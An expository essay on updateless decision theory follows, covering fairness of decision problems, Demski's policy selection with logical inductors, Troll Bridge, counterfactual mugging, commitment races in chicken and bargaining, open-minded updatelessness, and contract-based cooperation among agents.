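It is easy to invent problems that no sensible agent could do well on, such as one that pays only agents that decide by picking the alphabetically first option and punishes all others whatever they choose. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, therefore calls a problem fair only if the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem passes this test because the predictor responds only to the agent's choice.

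Chris Leong's question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* points out that Drescher's problem seems unfair, because two agents may both take only the closed box, but one may find it empty if it reached that decision by a computation too complicated for the predictor. One person who replied had defined three classes of fair problems and agreed that this one did not fit naturally into any of them. They had not managed to define a fair class for ordinary programs without oracles, and left this open. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* uses a slightly different criterion, treating problems as fair when the consequences of each action have easy proofs, and concedes that there is no good account of even slightly unfair problems.

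Another reply to Leong defends the problem by imagining a long series of similar games, in which the predictor is a logical inductor that knows how all the earlier games turned out. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's source code. The payoff then depends only on the policy, so the problem is fair in nearly the original sense. This defense seems right for the long run, but it does not help with a single game against a predictor that has had little chance to learn.

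A different defense is that the problem resembles real bargaining. One reply describes a game in which a person and an agent who can simulate that person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The person gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the person can't predict the agent in any detail. Writing 9 would not have been safe if the agent had been unable to simulate the person.

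Vaniver took a much stricter view of fairness in a comment on *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (jaek, 2019). Vaniver was not convinced that any problem is fair if others have access to the agent's source code or to copies of the agent, but acknowledged that this view seemed heretical. It would exclude most of the problems that proof-based agents were designed for, including the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs.

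Others doubt that the label matters. One commenter suggested looking instead for the decision theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems an agent will actually face. If one theory does well on problems like Drescher's and another on the rest, an agent could identify the kind of problem it faces, then apply the right theory.

This proposal assumes that the agent can identify the problem without much computation. One reader of Slepnev's model imagined a version where the agent gets nothing unless it prints a full simulation of the predictor before announcing its choice. Another commenter replied that the agent could treat its output as separate pieces, settle the choice of boxes early, and produce the simulation afterwards. But the first reader had also suggested encrypting the rules of the game, with the simulation as the key. The agent would then have to finish the long computation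 before it learned what problem it faced, so stopping early could not help. To get the million, it would have to be predictably willing to take only the closed box even after learning what was inside.

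## Deciding early how to use later reasoning

An agent can keep its choice predictable and still do long computations if it chooses a rule early and applies it to whatever it works out later. Abram Demski described such a method in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent has to choose the rule before it has proved much, so the method relies on the probabilities that a logical inductor gives to unproved statements. Levine suggests that an inductor could, for example, estimate how likely an opponent is to cooperate in cases where FairBot would find no proof.

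### Prices for logical statements

*Logical Induction* treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The market sets new prices each day while a separate process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n symbols.

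Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader's computing time on day n can be at most some polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stayed at 50 cents forever and the proof arrived on day 10. A trader that bought one share a day would never have more than $5 at risk, and after day 10 it would gain 50 cents every day. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

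Under this requirement, the prices must eventually reflect any pattern that a trader could spot, because otherwise the trader could profit from it forever. Some facts have no pattern that a fast program can find. If the distant digits of π are like this, the inductor learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents until it has time to compute the digit.

An inductor also has to price statements about its own prices, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". A trader that bought this statement below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would profit at any price. *Logical Induction* excludes such traders by requiring trades to change gradually with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has nothing to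 gain.

The definition barely constrains what an inductor believes early on. One could set every price to 0 on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor. The known bounds on how long an inductor takes to learn are also poor, and the algorithm does not make decisions.

### Predictable exploration

The obvious way to make decisions with an inductor is to run it to stage n, calculate the expected payoff of each action conditional on the agent taking it, and take the best one. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how this can fail in the 5-and-10 problem. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that action 2 pays nothing. The bet is void if the agent does not take action 2. The agent believes the price, takes action 1 and gets 5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time.

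To prevent this, the agent can explore by occasionally taking a random action. Exploration serves the same purpose for an inductor as the diagonal step does for a proof-based agent. If the agent explores 1% of the time, it will sometimes take action 2 and get 10. The misleading trader will then lose money, and the agent will learn to take action 2.

But random exploration shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and also receives $100 times the probability its own inductor assigned to its taking the $5. An agent that almost always took the $5 would get about $105 each time. When it occasionally took the $10 at random, the prediction would be the same, so it would get about $110. It would therefore learn to take the $10, its inductor would come to predict this, and it would end up with little more than $10.

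Demski's remedy in *Predictable Exploration* is to choose using the beliefs of an inductor that has run for less time. This early inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so it still considers every option possible. But another agent that runs its inductor for longer can predict the exploration and respond to it. In Newcomb's problem, when the agent explores by taking only the closed box, the predictor foresees this and fills the box. The agent then learns what it gains by predictably taking only that box.

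In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploring single actions this way would teach the agent the wrong lesson, because an opponent who foresees unconditional cooperation can safely defect. Demski therefore has the agent explore policies, which are rules for choosing an action. A policy called NicerBot estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. If two NicerBots start from estimates of 50% and each add one percentage point, their cooperation rates can rise step by step until both almost always cooperate. Some opponents will defect against NicerBot anyway, and a shrewd one might hold out for a more generous policy.

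### The algorithm

Policy selection combines these ideas. Let n be the latest stage to which the agent can run its inductor, and let f(n) be a much earlier stage, such as log n.

1. Run the inductor to stage f(n).
2. Consider a list of policies, each of which is a program that takes the inductor's beliefs at stage n and returns an action.
3. Use the beliefs at stage f(n) to estimate the expected payoff of each policy, on the supposition that the agent adopts it.
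4. Choose the policy with the highest estimate or, with a small probability, a policy at random.
5. Run the inductor on to stage n.
6. Apply the chosen policy to the new beliefs and take the action it returns.

The list of policies should grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast. When an agent picks the highest of many rough estimates, it tends to pick one that is too high. If this happened systematically, a trader could profit by betting that all the top-rated policies would do worse than their estimates. But the trader needs time to find those policies, so Demski suggests growing the list slowly enough for the trader to keep up. He expects a suitable rate exists but did not work it out.

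A policy can leave most of the thinking until later. In the prime-number problem, an early inductor may be unable to tell whether the number is prime. It can still choose the policy of answering if the inductor assigns either answer a probability above 50.05% by stage n, and passing otherwise. The policy "take whichever action looks best at stage n" puts off the whole decision.

One reader of *Predictable Exploration* inferred that an agent should decide as early as it can, because it can decide early to wait but can't move a late decision to an earlier stage. By the time it makes a late decision, others may have acted on what they could predict about the agent. The argument assumes that the agent can recognise at the early stage when waiting is better.

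### A predictor that stops at an intermediate stage

In agent simulates predictor, the agent runs its inductor to stage n and the predictor runs one only to an earlier stage g(n). Suppose n is 2²⁰, or about a million, and the predictor stops at √n, which is 1,024. If f(n) is log₂ n, the agent chooses its policy at stage 20, so the predictor has time to repeat that computation and see which policy the agent chose.

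| Policy chosen at stage 20 | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take whatever looks best at stage n | Empty | $1,000 |

Deciding to wait is a mistake here, because by stage n the agent will know the prediction and want both boxes. At stage 20, the contents of the closed box still appear to depend on the agent's policy, so it chooses a policy of taking only that box. At stage n it works out that the box is full, but its policy is still to leave the $1,000 in the other box.

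If f(n) were n/2, the agent would choose its policy at stage 524,288. By then it could have worked out what the predictor concluded at stage 1,024, so every policy would seem to leave the closed box unchanged. The agent would take both boxes and get $1,000.

The predictor is never completely certain, so Demski considers different rules for filling the closed box. If the predictor fills it whenever the agent is at least 95% likely to take only that box, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes 4% of the time, for an average of $1,000,040. If the amount in the closed box is proportional to that probability, each percentage point of taking both boxes costs the agent $10,000 and gains it $10, so the agent should always take only the closed box.

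These results hold in the limit as n grows. They also require f(n) to be far enough below g(n) for the predictor to run the inductor to stage f(n) and compare the policies.

### A bet on a logical coin

Nesov introduced a related problem called "counterfactual mugging" in 2009. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have paid after heads. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sets the request at $10 and the reward at $100.

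| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the agent would choose to pay if asked. Once it knows the coin landed heads, paying costs $10 and refusing costs nothing, so an agent that acts on its current beliefs refuses. An updateless agent pays because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

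The coin can also be logical, with "heads" meaning that some distant digit of π is even. The digit isn't random, but an inductor that hasn't computed it gives heads a probability of about 50%, so the expected values are the same as for an ordinary coin. But the agent can learn this result just by thinking for longer, so its action depends on whether stage f(n) comes before the stage at which its inductor works out the digit. The table shows what happens when n is 2²⁰ and the digit is even.

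| Inductor works out the digit at stage | f(n) = log log n, about 4 | f(n) = log n = 20 | f(n) = √n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| 100 | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| 5,000 | Pays | Pays | Pays |

This assumes the inductor's beliefs are already sensible when it chooses, which is doubtful at stage 4. It also assumes the inductor goes from 50% to near certainty all at once. If its confidence rises gradually, the policy of paying has the higher expected value as long as the probability of heads is below 10/11, or about 91%.

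*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* argues that problems with this structure are common. For example, someone with no secret may refuse to answer questions, even though refusing hurts them socially, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret. If they considered only the present occasion, they would see no reason to refuse.

An earlier attempt to make agents updateless in such cases used universal inductors, which are like logical inductors but receive no theorems. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that the resulting agent was updateless about which logical theory described its world, but it needed to be updateless about the results of computations. For the bet on π, the agent needs to treat both values of the digit as possible within the same arithmetic.

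### How early is early enough?

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because everything depends on f and the method doesn't include a way to choose it. If f grows slowly, the agent handles more logical coins correctly, but it trusts an inductor that has had less time to learn. The agent can accept bets on easily computed facts only if it takes seriously possibilities that a little more thought would rule out.

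If f grows slowly, the agent also takes longer to start choosing sensible policies. Suppose the inductor needs 30 stages before its estimates are any good. If f(n) is √n, the agent chooses well once n reaches 900. If f(n) is log n, n has to reach about a billion, and if f(n) is log log n, n has to have over 300 million digits.

Sometimes no stage is early enough. Demski imagines a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if the creator can predict that the agent will plant flowers. Planting makes the agent worse off, but less so than never existing. An agent that does not yet know whether it exists will choose to plant. But if its inductor starts with axioms about the agent, or with data from its senses, the inductor may be able to infer from the outset that the agent exists, and planting then seems to have no benefit.

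One reader suggested having the agent look for problems like these at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it found one. The reply was that a new inductor's beliefs aren't good enough to recognise them. Another reader proposed that the agent decide at an even earlier stage, f(f(n)), how to use its beliefs from stage f(n) to choose the policy. In the example with n = 2²⁰ and f(n) = log n, the agent would decide at stage 4 how to use its beliefs from stage 20.

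Demski replied that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. An AI that is too updateless might give up control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that updates too readily could miss opportunities to cooperate with distant agents that reason the same way.

A later commenter had tried adding stages and agreed that they can help in particular cases, but argued that there is still a trade-off, because more stages give the agent more protection against learning things too soon but also give more influence to a very early and possibly foolish stage. The commenter considered the general problem unsolvable. The agent's beliefs are erratic at an early stage, when it has learned too little, and by a late stage it has learned too much to get the benefit. The agent could know in advance where to stop only if it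 already knew which information it wanted.

This seems right for any fixed f meant to suit every problem. In agent simulates predictor, f(n) has to come before g(n), and in the bet on π it has to come before the inductor works out the digit. These stages are unrelated to each other and to how quickly the inductor learns. Demski thought a principled way to choose f would be surprising, but so would having nothing formal to say about it.

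### Troll Bridge

Choosing a slower f doesn't help in Troll Bridge, a problem that is mainly Sam Eisenstat's idea. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, and otherwise does nothing.

```
def U():
    if A() == "stay":
        return 5
    if exploring:
        return 0
    return 10
```

An agent that starts out believing that crossing is dangerous will cross only when it explores. The bridge then blows up every time, which seems to confirm the belief. Demski argues that even an agent that begins by crossing safely will eventually stop, so the problem is not just bad luck in the agent's starting beliefs. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

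1. Suppose the inductor has found a proof of B by the time the agent chooses.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It does so either because crossing looked best or because it was exploring.
3. The inductor respects the proof, so it expects crossing to pay about 0. Staying pays 5, so crossing did not look best.
4. The agent was therefore exploring, the troll blew up the bridge, and the agent got 0.
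5. Steps 2 to 4 show that B is true if the inductor has found a proof of it.
6. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves B.
7. Once the inductor finds that proof, the agent stops crossing except when it explores.

B is true in the end, but only because the agent believes it. The size of the loss hardly matters. If the explosion left the agent with 4.99 instead of 0, the same argument would stop it from crossing, even though it would risk only 0.01 for a possible gain of 5. This is because the agent has become almost certain that crossing would cause the explosion.

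With a small enough f(n), the inductor won't yet have found the proof when the agent chooses its policy. But the argument works for all large n at once, so an inductor that keeps running will eventually find it. If it finds the proof at stage 50, an agent with f(n) = √n stops crossing when n reaches 2,500. With f(n) = log n, the agent keeps crossing until n is about 10¹⁵. An agent that chose at stage 20 for every n might always choose before the inductor found the proof, but its choice of policy would never improve.

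Demski presented the proof as a sketch that he had not checked in detail. One reader doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money strongly favoured crossing. Demski answered that this trader would immediately lose all its money if the price of a statement jumps to $1 as soon as the statement has a proof. If prices only move quickly towards $1, he thought the result would probably be the same, but he could see how the difference might block the proof. Step 3 is the delicate step because a proof affects the agent only after the inductor has found it. The argument therefore needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem, with enough time for the inductor to adjust its prices.

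Removing exploration would stop the troll but would also bring back the misleading trader in the 5-and-10 problem. Proof-based agents face the same dilemma, since a similar troll can punish an agent whose diagonal step makes it cross. A simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning can avoid the trap if it starts out optimistic, because it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

### Living with an early choice

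After an agent chooses a policy at stage f(n), it follows that policy even if later reasoning reveals a better one. This may matter less than it seems, because a policy that would benefit from replacing itself with another that runs about as fast could instead look up what the inductor expects the other policy to do, and do the same. Demski thought one could probably prove something like this. But the early stage might not choose a policy clever enough to do this, and he would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use.

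*Understanding Trust* looks for conditions under which an updateless agent would not want to change its own decision procedure. It acknowledges that a logical inductor's early beliefs are "terrible" and asks how an agent could avoid being bound by them. Demski and colleagues illustrate the aim with a version of counterfactual mugging in which every possible bias of the coin is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the one that counts.

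Suppose the agent sees ten heads in a row, so the probability of another head is 11/12. If the coin lands tails, the predictor might ask only what the agent would have done after seeing those ten heads. A policy of paying after such a run is then worth 100/12 − 110/12, or about −$0.83, so the agent should refuse. Or the predictor might consider every sequence of practice tosses the agent could have seen, and pay out with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would have paid. In that case, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and pay.

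So an updateless agent can make full use of evidence when the predictor's reasoning takes the same evidence into account. More generally, an agent can divide its expected payoff among its possible observations. If its choice after one observation has a negligible effect on the payoffs and probabilities of the other observations, the updateless calculation agrees with ordinary updating. An agent that could treat its own computations this way would stop relying on its poor early beliefs whenever it had no particular reason to keep them.

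This is hard to extend to logical facts because it isn't clear what counts as an observation. Demski and colleagues suggest using the inductor's complete list of beliefs at the later stage as the observation. But at any stage, an inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement that lists all its later beliefs would be much longer than any of them. Eisenstat has proposed a variant, Bayesian logical induction, with extra rules for these long statements, so that changes in the inductor's beliefs look like ordinary updates on evidence.

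Further rules would help the inductor extend its beliefs about short statements to long ones. For example, to the extent that it believes every number has some property, it should believe that any particular number has it, even one that takes a very long time to write down. Demski and colleagues conjecture that rules of this kind are enough to define a satisfactory updateless agent, but they have not proved it. An earlier version, which Demski developed with Martín Soto, defined an updateless agent, but not a very good one.

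Even good early beliefs might not be enough when other agents are also choosing policies. By 2019, Demski had come to see this as a problem with updateless decision theory itself. An agent that chooses its policy early does so without seeing what the others have chosen. If two agents are rewarded for pressing the same one of two buttons, their early inductors may favour different buttons for no good reason. With more time, the agents could learn from how similar agents had behaved in similar games. Choosing whole policies instead of single actions reduces the time they have, while also giving them more options to compare.

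A single agent can reasonably judge all its possible situations from one set of early beliefs, but Demski saw no reason to expect separate agents to start from the same set. He still thought it was worth being updateless about ordinary observations, though he was uncomfortable treating logical facts so differently. He suggested, as one alternative, that agents could learn when to behave as if they were updateless.

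*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an online essay from March 2026, draws a similar distinction. Choosing a policy without updating makes good use of existing coordination, such as between one person's decisions at different times, but it does not help agents start coordinating if they have never considered each other. To start, they have to let some further computation influence their policies, such as working out the terms of a contract they could share.

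## Several agents choosing when to stop thinking

In chicken, an agent can gain by committing to go straight before it knows what its rival will do. A rival that learns of the commitment in time will swerve, so the committed agent gets 3 and the rival gets 1. But if both agents commit before either learns what the other has done, they crash and each gets 0.

Deciding whether to commit is therefore a game too. Suppose that two agents who both wait end up swerving:

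| First agent, second agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both wait | 2, 2 |
| First commits, second waits | 3, 1 |
| First waits, second commits | 1, 3 |
| Both commit | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of chicken again, with "commit" in place of "go straight". Let q be the probability that the rival commits early. An agent that commits gets 3(1 − q) on average and one that waits gets 2 − q, so committing is better whenever q is below one half. If both agents commit half the time, neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They crash a quarter of the time and average 1.5 each, although each would get 2 if both always waited.

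*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the same danger for AI systems. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before seeing that the other has too.

### A race without a shared clock

Daniel Kokotajlo calls this situation a commitment race. He considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and it will give in to a credible threat even if the other agent created the danger on purpose. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the other.

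As with logical time, "first" here refers to the order of each agent's reasoning, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the other in its own order, and at each stage responds to the commitments it has discovered so far. Suppose one agent commits at stage 20 of its reasoning, and another works this out at its own stage 500, before committing to anything. Then the first agent wins the race. But if the second agent had also committed at its own stage 20, neither would have known about the other's commitment, and they would crash.

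An agent therefore has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about other agents' programs, before it binds itself. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, so an agent also has to decide when to become updateless. The agents would be better off as a group if they all thought longer, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. They may end up bound by commitments they made when they understood very little.

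For example, Kokotajlo imagines two agents that both resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. Suppose they have $10 to divide, the second can use no more than $5, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each agent $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that is two thirds, so the first gets $6.67 and the second $3.33. If the first agent has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, their demands total $11.67. Each sees the other as a bully and has promised to retaliate.

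A commitment influences a rival only if the rival finds out about it. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested a driver could wear a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to look is rather like a commitment. The blindfolded driver has decided to act on prior beliefs, hoping the other driver will see this and adapt. If both drivers do this, each expecting the other to be watching, they can still crash.

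Another comment mentions an idea from discussions in 2009, that an agent can't always gain by thinking less, because similar opponents may decide to think less too. Suppose the rival makes the same choice as the agent with probability r, and the opposite choice otherwise. Committing is worth 3(1 − r) and waiting is worth 1 + r, so waiting is better when r is above one half. This could stop a race between near-copies. Agents that are less alike would first have to work out how similar they are, which requires thinking about each other.

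### What an updateless agent should let itself learn

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that being updateless does not remove an agent's reason to race, even though such an agent already acts on the policy that looked best before it learned anything. It still has to decide which later information its actions should depend on. If its action depends on what its rival does, it can avoid a crash, but a rival that foresees this can go straight and leave the agent to swerve.

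An agent can learn too much just by thinking. If it guesses what a rival will do, it is already crudely simulating the rival, and even with some elementary game theory it can work out what the rival has reason to do. An agent that recognises this may commit at once, before it thinks of anything that would weaken its position.

Learning everything and deciding afterwards what to use doesn't solve the problem. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, a rival can exploit it in the same way, and if it doesn't, the agent is ignoring the information after all. An agent that knew exactly which situations it would meet could commit to using a fact in some of them and ignoring it in others, but real agents can't list their future situations so completely. Soto concludes that there is no general rule for which information agents should act on, because that depends on what each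 agent believes when it chooses.

A game of chicken shows how much depends on those beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks its rival is stubborn with probability p and will then go straight whatever happens. Otherwise the rival is responsive, meaning it predicts the agent's policy and makes the best reply. If the agent commits to going straight, it gets 3 against a responsive rival and 0 against a stubborn one. If it thinks further, it will find out what the rival is doing and adapt. A responsive rival predicts this and goes straight, so the agent gets 1 against either type.

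| Probability that the rival is stubborn | Commit now | Think further |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 1 |

Thinking further has a higher expected value than committing only if p, the probability that the rival is stubborn, is above two thirds. If two agents each put p at 10%, both commit, expecting 2.7. Both get 0, because by committing, each acts as the stubborn rival that the other thought unlikely.

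The agent would do even better if it could swerve only for stubborn rivals, a policy worth 2.8 when p is 10%. But it would have to distinguish a rival that would go straight whatever happened from one that goes straight because it expects the agent to swerve. A responsive rival would also gain by making itself stubborn before the agent looked, so the race would start again.

Some kinds of thinking are probably safer than others. Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could keep running its logical inductor while putting off thinking about agents that might exploit it. This would give it time to become less foolish before it commits. Soto agrees that some areas look safe to explore. He also mentions unpublished results on updateless policies that are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run, but the results assume there is little information an agent would be better off not knowing.

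Another suggestion is that an agent be updateless about observations but act on anything it works out by computation. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, though it would refuse to pay in the bet on a digit of π. Soto replied that other agents might not follow the same rule. In chicken, a rival could commit early and rely on this agent to work out the commitment and swerve. An agent that follows the rule therefore avoids racing to commit first, but loses to agents that still race.

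### Refusing to reward early commitments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed an early relative of updateless decision theory, thinks updateless agents need not fear information. In his view, learning something never leaves a rational agent worse off unless others specifically punish it for knowing, and they would lose by punishing it. An updateless agent can learn that its rival has committed and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted.

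Yudkowsky illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose the agent considers $5 each fair and the other player demands $6. The agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other player gets slightly less than $5 on average. Making the demand earlier doesn't help, because the agent's response doesn't depend on who committed first.

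The same method works in chicken. The agent swerves with a probability slightly below 2/3 against a driver who has committed to going straight. The committed driver then averages slightly less than the 2 that each would get if both swerved. Using this deterrent also hurts the agent, which averages about 0.67 when it could get 1 by always swerving. If others know its policy, however, they have no reason to commit against it, so it should rarely have to accept this loss.

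Soto accepts that updateless agents need not avoid information, but the agents still have to agree on what is fair. In the earlier $10 example, suppose the first agent insists on the $6.67 that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it. The second considers $5 fair, so it accepts slightly less than three quarters of the time. The first averages just under $5 and the second just under $2.50, although each could have had $5. This is much better than a war, but they still lose money because of the standards of fairness they chose earlier.

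Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has thought about the problem since 2009 and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general theory. Dai thinks it plausible that agents can do no better than race as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there is an unsolved structural problem and said he was describing a property that a solution should have.

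A more elaborate proposal treats the choice of a decision rule as a strategic move. Each agent's program first tries to coordinate on a joint policy that both consider fair. If this fails, the program limits the other agent to slightly less than that agent would have received under the program's own standard of fairness. The other agent then does best by adopting this standard and making that easy to verify. But the other agent can use the same method with a different standard, and Soto points out that it might also punish agents whose standards are too far from its own. Agents could then gain by settling on a standard first, which moves the race to an earlier choice instead of ending it.

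Restricting agents to symmetric commitments, which bind both sides in the same way, has a similar weakness. Two agents that accepted the restriction would not race. Soto objects that this assumes the problem is already solved, because agents could race over whether to accept the restriction.

### Keeping the policy open to revision

An agent that commits early might do less harm if it could revise the commitment in a principled way. Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that have never thought of some relevant possibility. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of the possibility, it works out what probability it should have assigned to it at the outset. It then follows the policy that would have been best given those revised starting beliefs. A closed-minded agent would keep its original policy.

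In their example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor that moves first. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. At first she considers only normal predictors, which foresee her policy and make the best reply to it. Her best policy is to go straight whatever she sees, because a normal predictor will then swerve.

Suppose the predictor goes straight anyway. Alice now realises that it may be "crazy", meaning that it goes straight whatever her policy is. If she decides she should have given this a probability p at the outset, always going straight is worth −10p, and swerving when the predictor goes straight is worth −1. She therefore swerves if p is above 10%. If p is 5%, she goes straight, even though a normal predictor would have swerved and she is now certain to crash. She is still updateless about what she has seen, so she judges the policy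 by its value at the outset, which was −0.5.

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice. If p is above 10%, it can go straight, knowing that this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0 from the same predictor. Macé and colleagues also define a version of Alice that refuses to revise her policy whenever revising it would allow this kind of exploitation, but she would crash into every crazy predictor. They prefer the exploitable version because it does better on average by Alice's revised beliefs.

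In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo objected that the proposal brings back the race. Agents can commit to strange strategies so that others become aware of them, revise their starting beliefs and give in. The defenders answered that Alice would also have wanted to swerve if she had known about crazy predictors from the start, so this is no worse than if everyone were fully aware. That seems correct, but fully aware agents can race too. Kokotajlo allowed that an agent's starting beliefs may be harder to change than its current ones. If so, the proposal would weaken the race without ending it.

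An open-minded agent may also have a reason to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. If so, the agent still has to choose when to stop revising its policy.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues that an agent can also go wrong by closing its mind too early. Suppose an agent's early beliefs give a 50% probability to a world of lizards, who will reward it if its policy on Earth is to refuse counterfactual muggings. With the earlier payoffs, a policy of paying is worth $45 on Earth, so any lizard reward above $45 will make the agent refuse, even when it can see that it is on Earth. If the probability is only 1%, a reward above $4,455 has the same effect. Very broad starting beliefs are likely to include many strange possibilities like this. A reader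 replied that there might be as many worlds that punish the behaviour as reward it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel out.

Demski considers requiring agents to update eventually on every fact they learn, though he does not fully endorse this. Such an agent would stop trying to please imaginary lizards. But it would also eventually update on a real rival's commitment, so a rival that held out long enough might still win.

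### Deferring to a shared algorithm

Nesov has proposed that agents coordinate by letting the same small algorithm, which he calls a contract, influence their actions. The contract has the same output wherever it runs, just as 23 + 17 is 40 whoever works it out, so the agents need to understand the contract but don't have to predict each other in detail. In chicken, a contract could use a shared random number to choose who goes straight. Each agent would get an average payoff of 2, and they would never crash. A more capable contract could itself be an agent that examines the situations of everyone who follows it and decides what each should do.

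According to a comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, an agent should choose a contract that suits its values but should not base the choice on the specific consequences of following it, which usually remain unknown at least until everyone has signed. The contract can depend on who signs, which gives each signatory some influence over it. Once they have signed, further thinking no longer gives either agent an advantage over the other, because both will act on the contract's output. They can therefore commit early without cutting the reasoning short.

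A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* makes the related argument that a commitment is bad if it rules out later rounds of coordination. An agent that has thrown out its steering wheel can't adjust when it meets another that has done the same, but two agents bound by contracts could still let the contracts negotiate.

This works only if the agents find the same contract. If they can communicate, they can propose one openly, as people do with laws and social norms. Otherwise, each has to guess which contract the other would find obvious. They may also prefer different contracts. One that always gives the first driver right of way has a payoff of 3 for that driver and 1 for the other, so the first driver would gain by visibly committing to it before the other had signed anything. The advice to ignore specific consequences prevents this only if both agents follow it.

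Soto doubts that contracts can solve the problem in general, though he thinks they might help agents that are already fairly cooperative. Another sceptic asked how an agent could know that the other would follow the contract, since otherwise the resources spent on it would be wasted. Nesov answers that the contract has to determine who is likely to follow it, without relying on facts that only one of the agents knows. This seems to be the hardest part of the proposal, and he has not described an algorithm for it.

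Payor gives a more exact construction in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*. The members of a group agree on a trusted process X, which activates only after verifying that its activation will lead everyone to cooperate. Formally, let A be the statement that everyone cooperates. X activates exactly when there is a proof of "if X activates, then A". Suppose also that a proof of A is enough to make the members cooperate, so □A→A holds.

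1. Suppose that X activates. By its definition, there is a proof of "if X activates, then A".
2. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that X activates.
3. Together, these give a proof of A. The members therefore cooperate, and A is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove "if X activates, then A", which is the condition for X to activate. So X activates and everyone cooperates.

The group now needs only one process to decide when the reasoning is complete. In Payor's alternative, each member asks what would happen if everyone else could tell that it cooperates, and the proof handles the members one at a time. This takes more work, but Payor does not clearly prefer the single process, because others can manipulate that process if its verification is unreliable. Both constructions allow proofs of any length, so members with limited budgets would need bounded versions. The single-process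 construction also assumes that everyone wants the same A. In chicken, a group could build X around "both swerve" or "the first goes straight and the second swerves", and its members would have to choose between these before X could start.

Agents could also try to change when their commitments take effect. In one proposed protocol, commitments become binding only after a compulsory delay, when each agent can confirm or withdraw its own depending on what the others decide. The two AIs that each demanded 60% could then notice the conflict. According to the proposal, the delay by itself would lead to new races, presumably over who confirms first.

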